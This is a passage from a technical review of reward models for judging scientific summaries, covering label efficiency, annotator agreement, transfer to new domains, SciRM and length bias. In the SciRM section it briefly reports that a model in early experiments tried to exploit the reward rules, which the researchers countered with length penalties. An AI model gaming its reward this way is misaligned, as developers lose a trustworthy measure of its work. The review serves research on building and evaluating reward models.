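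Another result in the same study suggests that tests on familiar data can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on the general comparisons, then tested them on held-out items from the same collection and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. An ordinary reward model scored 69.3% on the held-out items and 74.1% on RewardBench. A generative one, which predicts A or B but skips GRAM's first stage, scored 66.8% and 80.0%. Choosing between these two models by the held-out items alone would therefore have favoured the one that did about six points worse on RewardBench. GRAM outperformed both models on each test, with 70.4% and 85.1%. RewardBench has no scientific summaries, so these results don't establish which design would do best on a new field of science.

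### Having the model explain its choices

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) get more training data from each human choice. They first train a language model to reason step by step. The model then judges each labelled pair several times, with varied prompts and without seeing the human label. The researchers pair every judgement that matches the label with every one that doesn't, so two matching and three non-matching judgements yield six training pairs from one human choice. Further training makes the matching judgements more likely than the non-matching ones.

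The main test in a specialist field used answers to patients' questions from iCliniq, a medical consultation site. It had 3,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing, mostly from one specialty or disease area. GFRIEND was right on 83.0% of the test comparisons, while a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same language model and trained on the same data was right on 68.0%. The language model scored 51.0% before this training, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained on these comparisons, scored 81.0%. With 500 test items, each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, so GFRIEND's two-point lead over GPT-4o could be chance, but its 15-point lead over the Bradley–Terry model is too large for that.

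The reason for the gain is less clear. The method gives each judgement one of four levels, depending on whether it was correct and how confident the model was while writing it. Training gives more weight to pairs of judgements whose levels are further apart. When the researchers removed only this weighting, accuracy fell from 83.9% (slightly different from the main result) to 66.2%. Yet with the level values they suggest, the heaviest pairs get at most twice the weight of the lightest. An effect of nearly 18 points is surprising for such a mild change in weighting, so another team should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

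Medical answers are closer to scientific summaries than dating posts are, but judging them doesn't require checking them against a long source. The training and test items also come from the same website and cover the same narrow subject, so the 83.0% result is evidence only of label efficiency.

In a separate run that tested generalisation more directly, the researchers trained on 3,000 general comparisons and tested on benchmarks from other sources. The Bradley–Terry model scored 46.7% on UltraFeedback, a set of general assistant responses, and 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set about safety. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing. GFRIEND scored 72.4% and 72.1%, but the original language model scored 62.9% and 66.4% when prompted to judge without this training. Much of GFRIEND's accuracy on unfamiliar material therefore did not come from the 3,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry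 model scored 61.2%, the original language model 65.0% and GFRIEND 80.4%. The Bradley–Terry model, which had a new scoring layer trained from scratch, did worse on all three benchmarks than the language model it was built from.

### Scoring features instead of text

A reward model needs fewer comparisons if it has less to learn from them. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to summaries of product reviews in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*. With experts from an e-commerce platform, they chose seven properties of a good summary: coverage of the product's aspects, coverage of the reviewers' opinions, faithfulness to those opinions, conciseness, relevance, freedom from invented content and correct language. A language model, Mistral-7B, scores each summary on all seven. The reward model is a small neural network that combines the seven scores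 into one, so it only has to learn how much each property matters relative to the others.

Domain experts compared 940 pairs of summaries to train this network. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, higher than the 0.44 implied by the Reddit labellers' agreement rate. The pairs may have been easier to judge, though, since the researchers prompted Mistral-7B to write good, slightly bad and very bad summaries for the products.

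Nath and colleagues evaluated the reward model indirectly, by training a summariser to maximise its score and then testing the summariser. People preferred the summariser's output to the best earlier system's 68% of the time. This human evaluation used a benchmark of only 32 products, with reviews from Amazon, as in training. Automatic and GPT-4 evaluations also covered reviews from Flipkart, an Indian retailer, but the task was the same.

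The paper says its method reduces the data needed by a factor of 21. That figure comes from dividing the about 20,000 comparisons in the smallest public preference dataset, which covers a different task, by the 940 used here. The researchers left out ordinary training from human feedback as a baseline because they said it needs far more data, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a standard reward model would have done with the same 940 comparisons.

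For scientific summaries, a developer could use features such as whether the summary overstates the finding. A few hundred comparisons might well be enough to learn weights for seven such features. But the features help only if the language model scores them accurately. If Mistral-7B can't tell a gene from a region of a chromosome, it will give the wrong summary of the cattle paper a high score for faithfulness, and no weighting of the seven scores can correct that. A change of field would then test the language model's knowledge more than the reward model's training. Even with accurate scores, the learned weights could fail, for example if conciseness matters less in a 190-word summary than in a single sentence.

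### Ratings and artificial comparisons

Böhm and colleagues trained a reward function on a small set of 2,500 rated news summaries in 2019, before these methods existed. A rating carries more information than a choice between two summaries, since ratings of five summaries of one article imply up to ten comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues report that people preferred the resulting summariser to one trained to maximise ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE was a weak baseline, since in the Reddit study labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score only about 57% of the time, even for summaries from models not trained on human feedback. The preference for the summariser also doesn't measure how accurate the reward function is, on news or any other text.

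Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022), in *Make The Most of Prior Data*, went further and had a program create the comparisons. It followed three rules for each document:

- A summary of the document beats a summary of a different document.
- A long machine-written summary beats a short one.
- The human-written summary beats a machine-written one of similar length.

The study's reward model learned from 1,000 or 2,000 documents per dataset and predicted the outcomes of comparisons better than two earlier designs, including the one from Ziegler and colleagues. The training and test documents came from the same three datasets, which covered American legislation, Reddit posts and Japanese news. More importantly, the test comparisons followed the same three rules as the training comparisons. High accuracy therefore shows that a model has recovered those rules, but nobody had checked the individual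 comparisons against a reader's choice. The researchers later simulated a reader who sometimes chose at random and otherwise picked the summary with the higher ROUGE score.

The rules are a poor fit for science. A reward model can learn to tell a summary of the cattle paper from one of an immunology paper without learning anything about errors in genetics. The second rule builds in a bias towards longer summaries. Nguyen and colleagues defend it with earlier research in which people found longer summaries clearer and more informative, but a researcher scanning a list of papers wants one sentence. Artificial comparisons are so easy to generate that they could far outnumber a few hundred real ones and outweigh the experts' preferences.

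### Training sets with high, low and mixed agreement

A developer who can afford only a small training set might try to keep it clean by including only comparisons on which annotators agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the Reddit data. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using only comparisons with votes from more than one person. The first set had the highest agreement and the second the lowest, and both prioritised comparisons with many votes. The third matched the original data's mix of agreement levels, and the fourth was a random sample.

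Annotators agreed much more on some comparisons than on others. All 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man, while another 22 split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends largely on how much the summaries differ in quality, so a set containing only high-agreement comparisons consists mostly of easy choices.

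They trained one reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons from the Reddit data. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set clearly the lowest. Part of the mixed set's advantage may come from the test comparisons, which were a random sample and so had agreement levels closer to the mixed set's than to the high-agreement set's.

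The researchers also tested the reward models on another source, comparing their scores with the expert ratings of news summaries in SummEval. The table gives Kendall's tau for the most accurate version of each model. "Consistency" means factual agreement with the article.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
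| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the mixed set's strong results for coherence and relevance, which automatic measures usually capture badly. But consistency matters at least as much for scientific summaries, and there the mixed set did far worse than the high-agreement set. One possible reason is that people agree more easily when one summary contains a plain factual error, so the high-agreement set includes more of these errors. The random set has the best average across the four columns, although Gooding and Mansoor describe its composition as close to that of the mixed set. The two sets' consistency scores of 0.69 and 0.35 suggest that chance had a large effect, as expected with only one model per set. The low-agreement set's poor results are more trustworthy because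 they appear in every column.

Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a small summariser on Reddit posts. The mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst, while the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. They evaluated these summaries only by their ROUGE scores against the Reddit users' own summaries, so it's unclear whether people would have noticed any difference.

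### Filtering out disagreement or keeping it

Filtering is most justified when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. If one geneticist missed an error that two others caught, the reward model learns something false from the minority vote, and a small set has few other comparisons to outweigh it. The weak results from the low-agreement set support removing at least the pairs on which annotators were almost evenly split.

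Comparisons on which annotators disagree may be worth keeping, because much of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. In SciArena, for example, most of it seemed to come from lasting differences in taste between researchers. Filtering by agreement would remove the comparisons that show these differences, along with most close calls between two good summaries. A reward model has to make many such calls once the summariser is reasonably good. Filtering the test set in the same way would also inflate accuracy by dropping the hard items.

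Soft labels are a way to keep the disagreement without treating a narrow majority as unanimous. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a summary. If three out of four geneticists prefer A, the label is 0.75, and the loss becomes

loss = −0.75 ln P − 0.25 ln(1 − P)

where P is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A. The loss is lowest at P = 0.75, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. For the evenly split road-trip pair, it is lowest when both summaries have the same score. With an ordinary label for the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the scores apart even when people can hardly separate the summaries. GRAM uses a cruder version called label smoothing, which treats every choice as if it were slightly uncertain, whether the annotators were unanimous or divided.

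Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use soft labels to train a weighted set of reward models. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should also score A higher. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the error that remains. The method doesn't require data on who cast which vote.

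They tested it on four datasets, including 3,217 pairs of Reddit summaries with an average of 7.6 annotators per pair. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On all four datasets, a group of two to four reward models matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single model could if its whole vote went to the summary it scored higher. This comparison is fair for a summariser that simply maximises one reward, but less fair to a Bradley–Terry model, which can represent a divided vote on its own by predicting a probability such as 0.7. The reward models for Reddit summaries ranked texts more similarly than those for the other datasets did, so tastes may have varied less there.

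These results don't show whether a developer should filter comparisons. Halpern and colleagues, who consider pairwise accuracy the wrong measure for their purpose, measured calibration instead, and Gooding and Mansoor didn't try soft labels. Both studies also relied on far more human work than you would expect from their numbers of comparisons. The 3,217 Reddit pairs took about 24,000 judgements. At five minutes per judgement, a geneticist would need about 2,000 hours to make that many.

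With fewer votes, agreement is hard to measure. Suppose three geneticists judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. If geneticists in general split 70 to 30 on a pair, it will pass this filter 37% of the time. If they split evenly, it will pass 25% of the time. The filtered set would still contain many contested pairs, including some where the less popular summary is marked as the clear winner.

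Soft labels may not require repeated votes. If one randomly chosen geneticist judges each pair, the ordinary loss on that single vote equals, on average, the loss with the true soft label. A developer with money for 900 judgements could therefore collect one vote on each of 900 pairs instead of three votes on each of 300, and the reward model would be trained on summaries of more papers. The developer would have to collect votes from a mix of geneticists, and would still need two votes on each of a smaller group of pairs to estimate the agreement ceiling.

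## Tests on new subject domains

A reward model that learns quickly from immunologists' choices may still rank genetics summaries incorrectly. To check, researchers must test it on comparisons from a domain it wasn't trained on. Several teams have done this, mostly using texts for general readers and preferences from non-experts.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the best-known positive result, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

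Relative to the labellers' own agreement rate, the larger model seems to have lost little accuracy between Reddit posts and news articles. Its accuracy was 2.2 points above that rate on Reddit and 0.4 points below it on news, a drop little larger than the standard error of the Reddit figures alone. Model size also helped about as much on news as on Reddit. The larger model was 4.1 points more accurate than the smaller one on news, close to the 4.3 points expected from the Reddit trend of 1.8 points per doubling in size. Still, a model that nearly matches the labellers' agreement rate may be well short of the highest achievable accuracy.

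The test also left out the need for specialist knowledge, which makes scientific summaries difficult to judge. Reddit posts and news articles are written for general readers, so the labellers didn't need to know the subject. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to the news site's highlights, and in 10 of them the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. Anyone who reads the article can catch a serious error like that, but it takes training to notice "gene" in place of "region" in a summary of the cattle paper.

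News articles also lose little when cut short, because journalists put the main points first. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 as a summary, compared with 5.54 for the highlights, partly because the three sentences were longer. When the team moved their summarisers from Reddit to news, they cut articles to a maximum of 512 tokens. They built the reward model from one of these summarisers, so it presumably had the same limit. In a scientific paper, the result that a summary misreports may come thousands of tokens in, so it could be missing from the reward model's input.

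Stiennon and colleagues also report that a summariser trained against the reward model on Reddit posts wrote good news summaries without further training. This does not show that the reward model can judge news summaries, because the summariser could have learned habits on Reddit that happened to suit news articles.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, later used the same kind of shift to compare two types of reward model. One was the explicit type described so far. The other came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the summariser itself on the comparisons, making preferred texts more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. A DPO-trained model still contains an implicit reward, because a developer can score any text y for a source x by how much more probable training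 has made it:

r(x, y) = β log( π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_DPO and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the text, and β is a constant. Computing this score requires no training beyond that of the summariser, which would appeal to a developer on a small budget.

Lin and colleagues first trained both types on three collections of chat responses, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons from the training collection, the two types did about equally well, and the explicit type was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On comparisons from other collections, it was ahead in over 90%. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit type was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

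These shifts mixed many changes, so the researchers also ran two controlled tests with the smallest model. In the first, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles judged by the same labellers. In the second, they kept the prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 then judged. The explicit reward model did better under both shifts. The models are small and old, but, as in the GRAM study, accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted which type would transfer better. GENIES, a benchmark from 2023, had already covered a much wider range of 69 shifts and found that reward models did not, by default, learn to judge whether a response followed its instructions.

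### Transfer between collections with different judges

A move from immunology to genetics changes the judges as well as the texts. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested shifts that changed both in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, although none of their texts were scientific. Their three datasets comparing the helpfulness of responses were Anthropic Helpful, with choices made by people; HelpSteer3, with graded preferences from several annotators; and UltraFeedback, with ratings by GPT-4. The three comparing harmlessness were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

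The study is about weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers use this to imitate a future in which people supervise models whose work they can't fully judge. For each collection, Le and colleagues split the training comparisons into two halves and then did the following:

1. They trained a small reward model, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on the first half with its original labels.
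2. They had this small model label the second half, recording a probability for each pair instead of a plain choice.
3. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on those labels alone.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on original labels, as a reference.
5. They tested all of these on held-out comparisons from the same collection and from the other two in its category, without any further training.

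Developers with real expert labels can learn the most from the reference models. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama versions on the helpfulness collections.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

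Only accuracies in the same column can be compared fairly, because some collections are harder to predict than others. On Anthropic Helpful, for instance, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.7 points less accurate than one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues made the same comparison for all 24 transfers, across both categories and two families of language model, and found an average loss of 5.22 points.

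The study's accuracies imply that the average loss was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). The helpfulness models were right on 76% of comparisons from their own collection and 68% from the others, so they kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reward models trained on the other two harmlessness collections did 3 to 7 points better than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. More training comparisons from the target domain don't always give better accuracy than fewer from another. RAIL has fewer than a third as many training comparisons as PKU-SafeRLHF, yet the Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 89.3% for the one trained there.

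Judging scientific summaries is probably more like judging helpfulness than judging safety. People with different backgrounds can recognise a dangerous answer, but how much detail makes an answer helpful depends on who asked. The largest losses, of about 12 to 14 points, were all between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. These collections differ in both annotators and length, with preferred responses averaging 389 tokens in one and 56 in the other. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of topic, style, length and judges.

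A loss of this size also matters when a developer uses the reward model to choose among several texts. The researchers tested how often Llama reward models trained on weak labels picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best response 53.6% of the time, and one trained on HelpSteer3 did so 45.2% of the time.

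The weak labels caused a smaller loss than the change of collection. Under ordinary training, they added 1.15 points to the average loss of 5.22. This matters to a developer who can afford only a few geneticists' choices, and who could train a small reward model on them and use it to label thousands of further pairs. But the weak model had at least 3,931 comparisons to learn from in every collection. A small model trained on 300 comparisons would make more mistakes, and the larger model trained on its labels could learn them.

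On average, the large models kept their gains over their weak teachers on new data, although the study's title suggests that these gains disappear. Under ordinary training, the large models beat their teachers by 1.2 points on the collection they had trained on and by 2.4 points on the others. Both lost accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons, but the teachers lost more. The gains did disappear in some individual cases. For example, a Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that collection but was no better than its teacher on RAIL.

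Le and colleagues think that training on one collection may pull a model's representations towards features specific to that collection. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model's representation of a response moves away from that of the original language model. It reduced the extra points lost with weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. They applied the penalty only to models trained on weak labels, so it's unclear whether it would also reduce the 5.22 points lost with original labels. The penalty also didn't help everywhere. With it, the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was slightly better than its teacher on that collection but 2.6 points worse on Anthropic Helpful.

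### SciRM and new tasks in scientific writing

The closest of these tests to scientific summaries is in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, which introduces a scorer called SciRM. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, SciRM reads a piece of scientific writing together with a written criterion, a scoring scale and an example for each possible score, then writes out its reasoning and gives a score. The score is 0 or 1 for some criteria and 1 to 5 for others. Users can change the criterion without retraining the model because it is part of the input.

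The training set was large, with 58,712 items on two tasks. In the related-work task, SciRM judged passages about earlier research, for example by checking whether a sentence citing a paper is consistent with that paper. These passages came from papers in language processing and machine learning. In the review task, it judged peer-review comments on criteria such as how easily the authors could act on them. The labels for these comments came partly from people and partly from a synthetic source.

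The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model sampled several answers to each item and earned 1.5 points for the correct score, 0.5 for a wrong score on the right scale, and less for answers that broke the format. To prevent the attempts to exploit these rules seen in early experiments, the researchers also penalised very short or very long answers. In the second stage, the model was given its earlier reasoning without the score and had to reconsider. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one, and lost 0.5 for staying wrong and 1 for changing a right score to a wrong one. The researchers call the model trained in both stages SciRM-Ref. The two stages together took about three days on a single graphics processor.

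They then tested the models on new items from the two training tasks and on two tasks absent from training. The table shows the share of items each model scored correctly. The last three rows show results for general language models without this training.

| Model | Related work (trained) | Review comments (trained) | Novelty assessments (new) | Revisions (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciRM, first stage only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
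| SciRM-Ref | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Gains on the trained tasks were substantial, especially for review comments, where a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o3-mini by about ten points. Scores rose less, from 0.67 to 0.73, for judging whether a citing sentence fits the cited paper, the part of the related-work task that most resembles checking a summary.

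The researchers also tested whether SciRM could apply criteria it hadn't seen. They trained a version without two of the review criteria: whether the authors can act on a comment, and whether it refers to a specific part of the paper. On the first, this version beat every general model, scoring above 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the starting model. On the second, it beat most of them, including the starting model, but not Qwen3-8B, o3-mini or GPT-5.2. Training on some criteria therefore helped with others. But the two omitted criteria applied to the same kind of text, from the same dataset, as the review criteria kept in training. One of those was helpfulness, and comments that authors can act on are often helpful.

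The results on unseen tasks are much weaker than the researchers suggest when they conclude that their models generalise to these tasks and outperform the baselines. In the novelty task, the model read two short assessments of a paper's originality, one written by people and one by a language model, and had to decide whether they reached the same verdict. The test had only 76 pairs, of which 56 were "aligned". Always answering "aligned" would score 73.7%, the same as SciRM-Ref. The starting model scored 71%, about two pairs fewer, and in a test this small each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

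Accuracy alone could understate SciRM-Ref's ability, because a model can score well by always giving the common answer. The appendix also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs given an answer that deserved it) with recall (the share of pairs deserving an answer that got it). Always answering "aligned" would earn an F1 of 0.42 if both answers count equally, or 0.63 if each counts in proportion to its frequency. (The reported score can't be F1 for "aligned" alone, because a model with 74% accuracy on these pairs would then score at least 0.78.) SciRM-Ref scored 0.70, so it could tell some of the pairs apart. But the starting model scored 0.69, so SciRM-Ref seems to have had this ability before training.

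The first stage may even have hurt accuracy, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and recovered only after the second stage, but with so few pairs the drop could be due to chance. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-5.1 decided what verdict each machine-written assessment had reached. In one pair, the first assessment called a paper's novelty limited, while the second called its approach novel but its advances largely incremental. The pair is labelled as a disagreement, but a reasonable reader might not see it as one.

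The revision test is much larger, with 6,184 items. The model received a paragraph from a scientific paper, an instruction such as removing inessential ideas, and a revised paragraph. It judged whether the revision followed the instruction and whether it improved the paragraph. SciRM-Ref's accuracy was 0.78, five points above the starting model's, which is too large a gap to be sampling error on this many items. The gap in F1 was three points (0.75 against 0.72). Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size without SciRM-Ref's additional training, did better on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.80. For this task, switching to a newer language model would have improved results more than training the old one on 58,712 items about other kinds of scientific writing.

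SciRM-Ref averaged 0.76 over all four tasks, just ahead of o3-mini at 0.75, but half of that average comes from tasks it trained on. On the two new tasks, SciRM-Ref averaged 0.76 and o3-mini 0.81. These tasks changed the assignment, not the field, so a reward model that moves from immunology to genetics but keeps the same assignment could do better or worse. With scores of only 0 or 1, two good summaries of the same paper will often tie, so SciRM could not rank them without combining several criteria.

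### Misreading or a different standard

Suppose a reward model trained on immunologists' preferences is 75% accurate on immunology summaries and 62% accurate on genetics summaries. These figures alone can't explain the drop. The model may have misinterpreted the genetics summaries, for example by failing to distinguish a gene from a region. Or it may have interpreted them correctly but applied the immunologists' standard, while the geneticists wanted something else, such as more detail about the method.

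A developer can test for misreading by inserting errors that no expert would defend. Stiennon and colleagues did this by swapping people's roles in summaries of Reddit posts, and their larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. A geneticist could replace "region" with "gene" in correct summaries. If the reward model often scored the false version higher, it would be misreading the summaries, whatever the geneticists' tastes. Passing the test would suggest that its disagreements with geneticists more likely come from a difference in standards, though it might still miss other kinds of error.

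The study by Le and colleagues contains a hint of each problem. When they replaced a small reward model trained on HelpSteer3 with a large one trained on original labels, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 53.0% to 61.0% in the Llama family, which would be expected if the small model had often misread the responses. In the Qwen family, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 58.4%, although the large model was 3.5 points better on HelpSteer3, which suggests that the two datasets' annotators wanted different things.

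If the reward model misreads genetics texts, a developer might try a larger language model, or training on unlabelled genetics texts, as the GRAM results suggest. If geneticists judge summaries by different standards, better reading won't help. The developer then has to give the model the geneticists' preferences, either by collecting their comparisons for training, as researchers do when they train a reward model on scientists' ratings in one field, or by describing the preferences in the input.

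Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether existing reward models can follow such a description. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 questions and writing tasks, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and well structured the responses were. A language model then wrote a separate request for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. In an example about the meaning of "armed robbery", one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

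This design isolates a difference in standards, because the same four texts appear under every request and only the right choice changes. A reward model that ignored the request and always ranked the responses in the same order would be right on half of the pairs and pick the best of four a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and prompted language models. The highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and, for a different model, 49.27% at picking the best of four. The top models adjusted to the reader to some extent, but when choosing among four responses, even the best model picked one meant for someone else about half the time.

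The models were also sensitive to wording. Zhou and Li paraphrased each request twice. The model with the best pairwise accuracy, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions only 58% of the time. The model that was best at picking from four responses, a language model with 235 billion parameters prompted to rank them, did so 16% of the time. A developer might therefore get a different ranking by adding "for a researcher in genetics who may cite this" to the input instead of "for a geneticist deciding whether to cite the paper".

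Experts' preferences may be harder for a reward model to follow than those in RMGAP, where language models wrote both the requests and the responses. The preferences in RMGAP were about style, which a request can state in a sentence, but a geneticist may not be able to say in advance which details of a marker map a summary should keep. A reward model trained only on immunologists' comparisons would also be unlikely to learn to use a description of the reader, because that description would have been the same in every training example.

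## Tests on summaries of different length

Even if the field, the judges and the writing model stay the same, a reward model can fail when the summaries get longer. Suppose immunologists have compared only one-sentence summaries, and a developer wants to rank 190-word summaries of other immunology papers. The reward model learned how much weight to give length from pairs that differed by only a few words. Most experiments on this problem use Reddit posts, chat responses or school mathematics rather than scientific summaries. SciArena comes closest, because its voters are working scientists.

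### A fault that short summaries hide

A reward model has length bias when length affects its scores more than the judges' preferences justify. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a summary's score for every extra token, whatever that token contributes. The shorter of two summaries is better and would score 1.0 higher without this bias. The table shows how their scores compare as the worse summary gets longer.

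| Extra tokens in the worse summary | Lead of the better summary | Predicted probability that a person prefers the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.27 |

In the Reddit study, the users' own summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so two summaries in that range differ by at most 24 tokens. At that gap, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly and gets full credit in pairwise accuracy. When the gap is 100 tokens and the quality of each summary is unchanged, the model ranks the worse one higher.

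Accuracy within the short range would hardly reveal the fault. A gap of 24 tokens adds 0.48 to the longer summary's score, so the fault can only reverse the ranking of pairs in which the shorter summary's true advantage is below 0.48. People choose the better summary in such pairs less than 62% of the time, so the extra mistakes look like ordinary disagreement. The fault causes no mistakes when the longer summary is better.

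The judges may have made no mistakes. If ten more tokens in a one-sentence summary usually add a useful fact, a rate of 0.02 per token may describe the immunologists' preferences quite well. The error comes from applying the same rate to a 190-word summary, where the next hundred tokens may only repeat what the reader already knows.

### Edited summaries in the Reddit study

Stiennon and colleagues tested for length bias with edited summaries. Labellers made small changes to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which was the edited one. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures, along with the results for edits that made the summary longer:

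| Effect of the edit | Reward model preferred the edit | People preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The averages imply that about three quarters of the edits lengthened the summary. That is why the reward model seems only two points behind people overall, although it is ten points behind on edits that shortened it.

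The labellers also favoured lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, by 12 points, compared with 23 points for the reward model. Roughly half of the model's preference for length therefore matches the labellers' choices, perhaps because the lengthening edits were better, and the rest looks like length bias.

The researchers also tested extra length that added nothing, by having the reward models compare a post's title with the same title written twice. The model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the single title 84.6% of the time, but the larger and generally more accurate model did so only 58.4% of the time. A larger language model therefore doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error.

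On ordinary pairs, the reward model favoured longer summaries only slightly more than people did. When both summaries came from a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser trained to imitate Reddit users, labellers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the larger reward model chose it 60.3% of the time. With a smaller summariser, both figures were about 54%. The three-point difference might not be bias, because a perfect scorer would always choose the summary most people prefer. If 57% of people preferred the longer summary in every pair, such a scorer would choose the longer one every time. This can't explain the result for shortening edits, because most people preferred those edits.

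### Extra words and extra coverage

Length also complicated the evaluation of the summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained against their reward model. It wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did, and labellers preferred its summaries about 70% of the time. To estimate how much of this was due to length, the researchers fitted a regression to the human comparisons:

log-odds of preferring A = s(A) − s(B) + b × ln(length of A / length of B)

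Here s(A) and s(B) are the general strengths of the summarisers that wrote A and B, and b is the weight of length. The last term is zero when both summaries have the same length. Setting it to zero lowered the estimated preference for the trained summariser by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of that summariser's advantage over the imitation-trained one of the same size.

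Those five points may partly reflect better summaries. When labellers rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, the trained summariser had improved most in coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words. The regression removes the benefit of this useful content along with any credit for padding. It also measures the labellers' choices between summarisers, not the reward model's own scores.

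The labellers' ratings of news summaries suggest that extra length raises the rating more when a summary is short. For each source of summaries, the researchers estimated how much 100 more characters raised the rating on a seven-point scale. For six models whose summaries averaged 127 to 175 characters, the gain ranged from 0.30 to 1.28 points, with a mean of 0.69. For four sources with averages of 300 to 475 characters, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, with a mean of 0.29. These sources differed in quality as well as length, so the comparison is rough. But if the pattern is real, a reward model that learned the right weight for length on short summaries would give length more than twice the correct weight on longer ones.

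### The length coefficient in SciArena

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how the length of SciArena's answers affected researchers' votes. They added it to the Bradley–Terry model as they had done with citations:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B) + γz))

β(A) and β(B) are the strengths of the two language models, z is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is the length coefficient. Their estimate of γ was 0.141. They compare it with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, a site for general conversations, 0.27 for Vision Arena, where people ask about images, and 0.33 for Search Arena.

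A coefficient of 0.141 means that, when two language models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one unit of z wins 53.5% of the time. With coefficients of 0.25 to 0.33, the figure would be 56% to 58%. The comparison assumes that all four sites scaled length in the same way, since doubling the unit doubles the coefficient.

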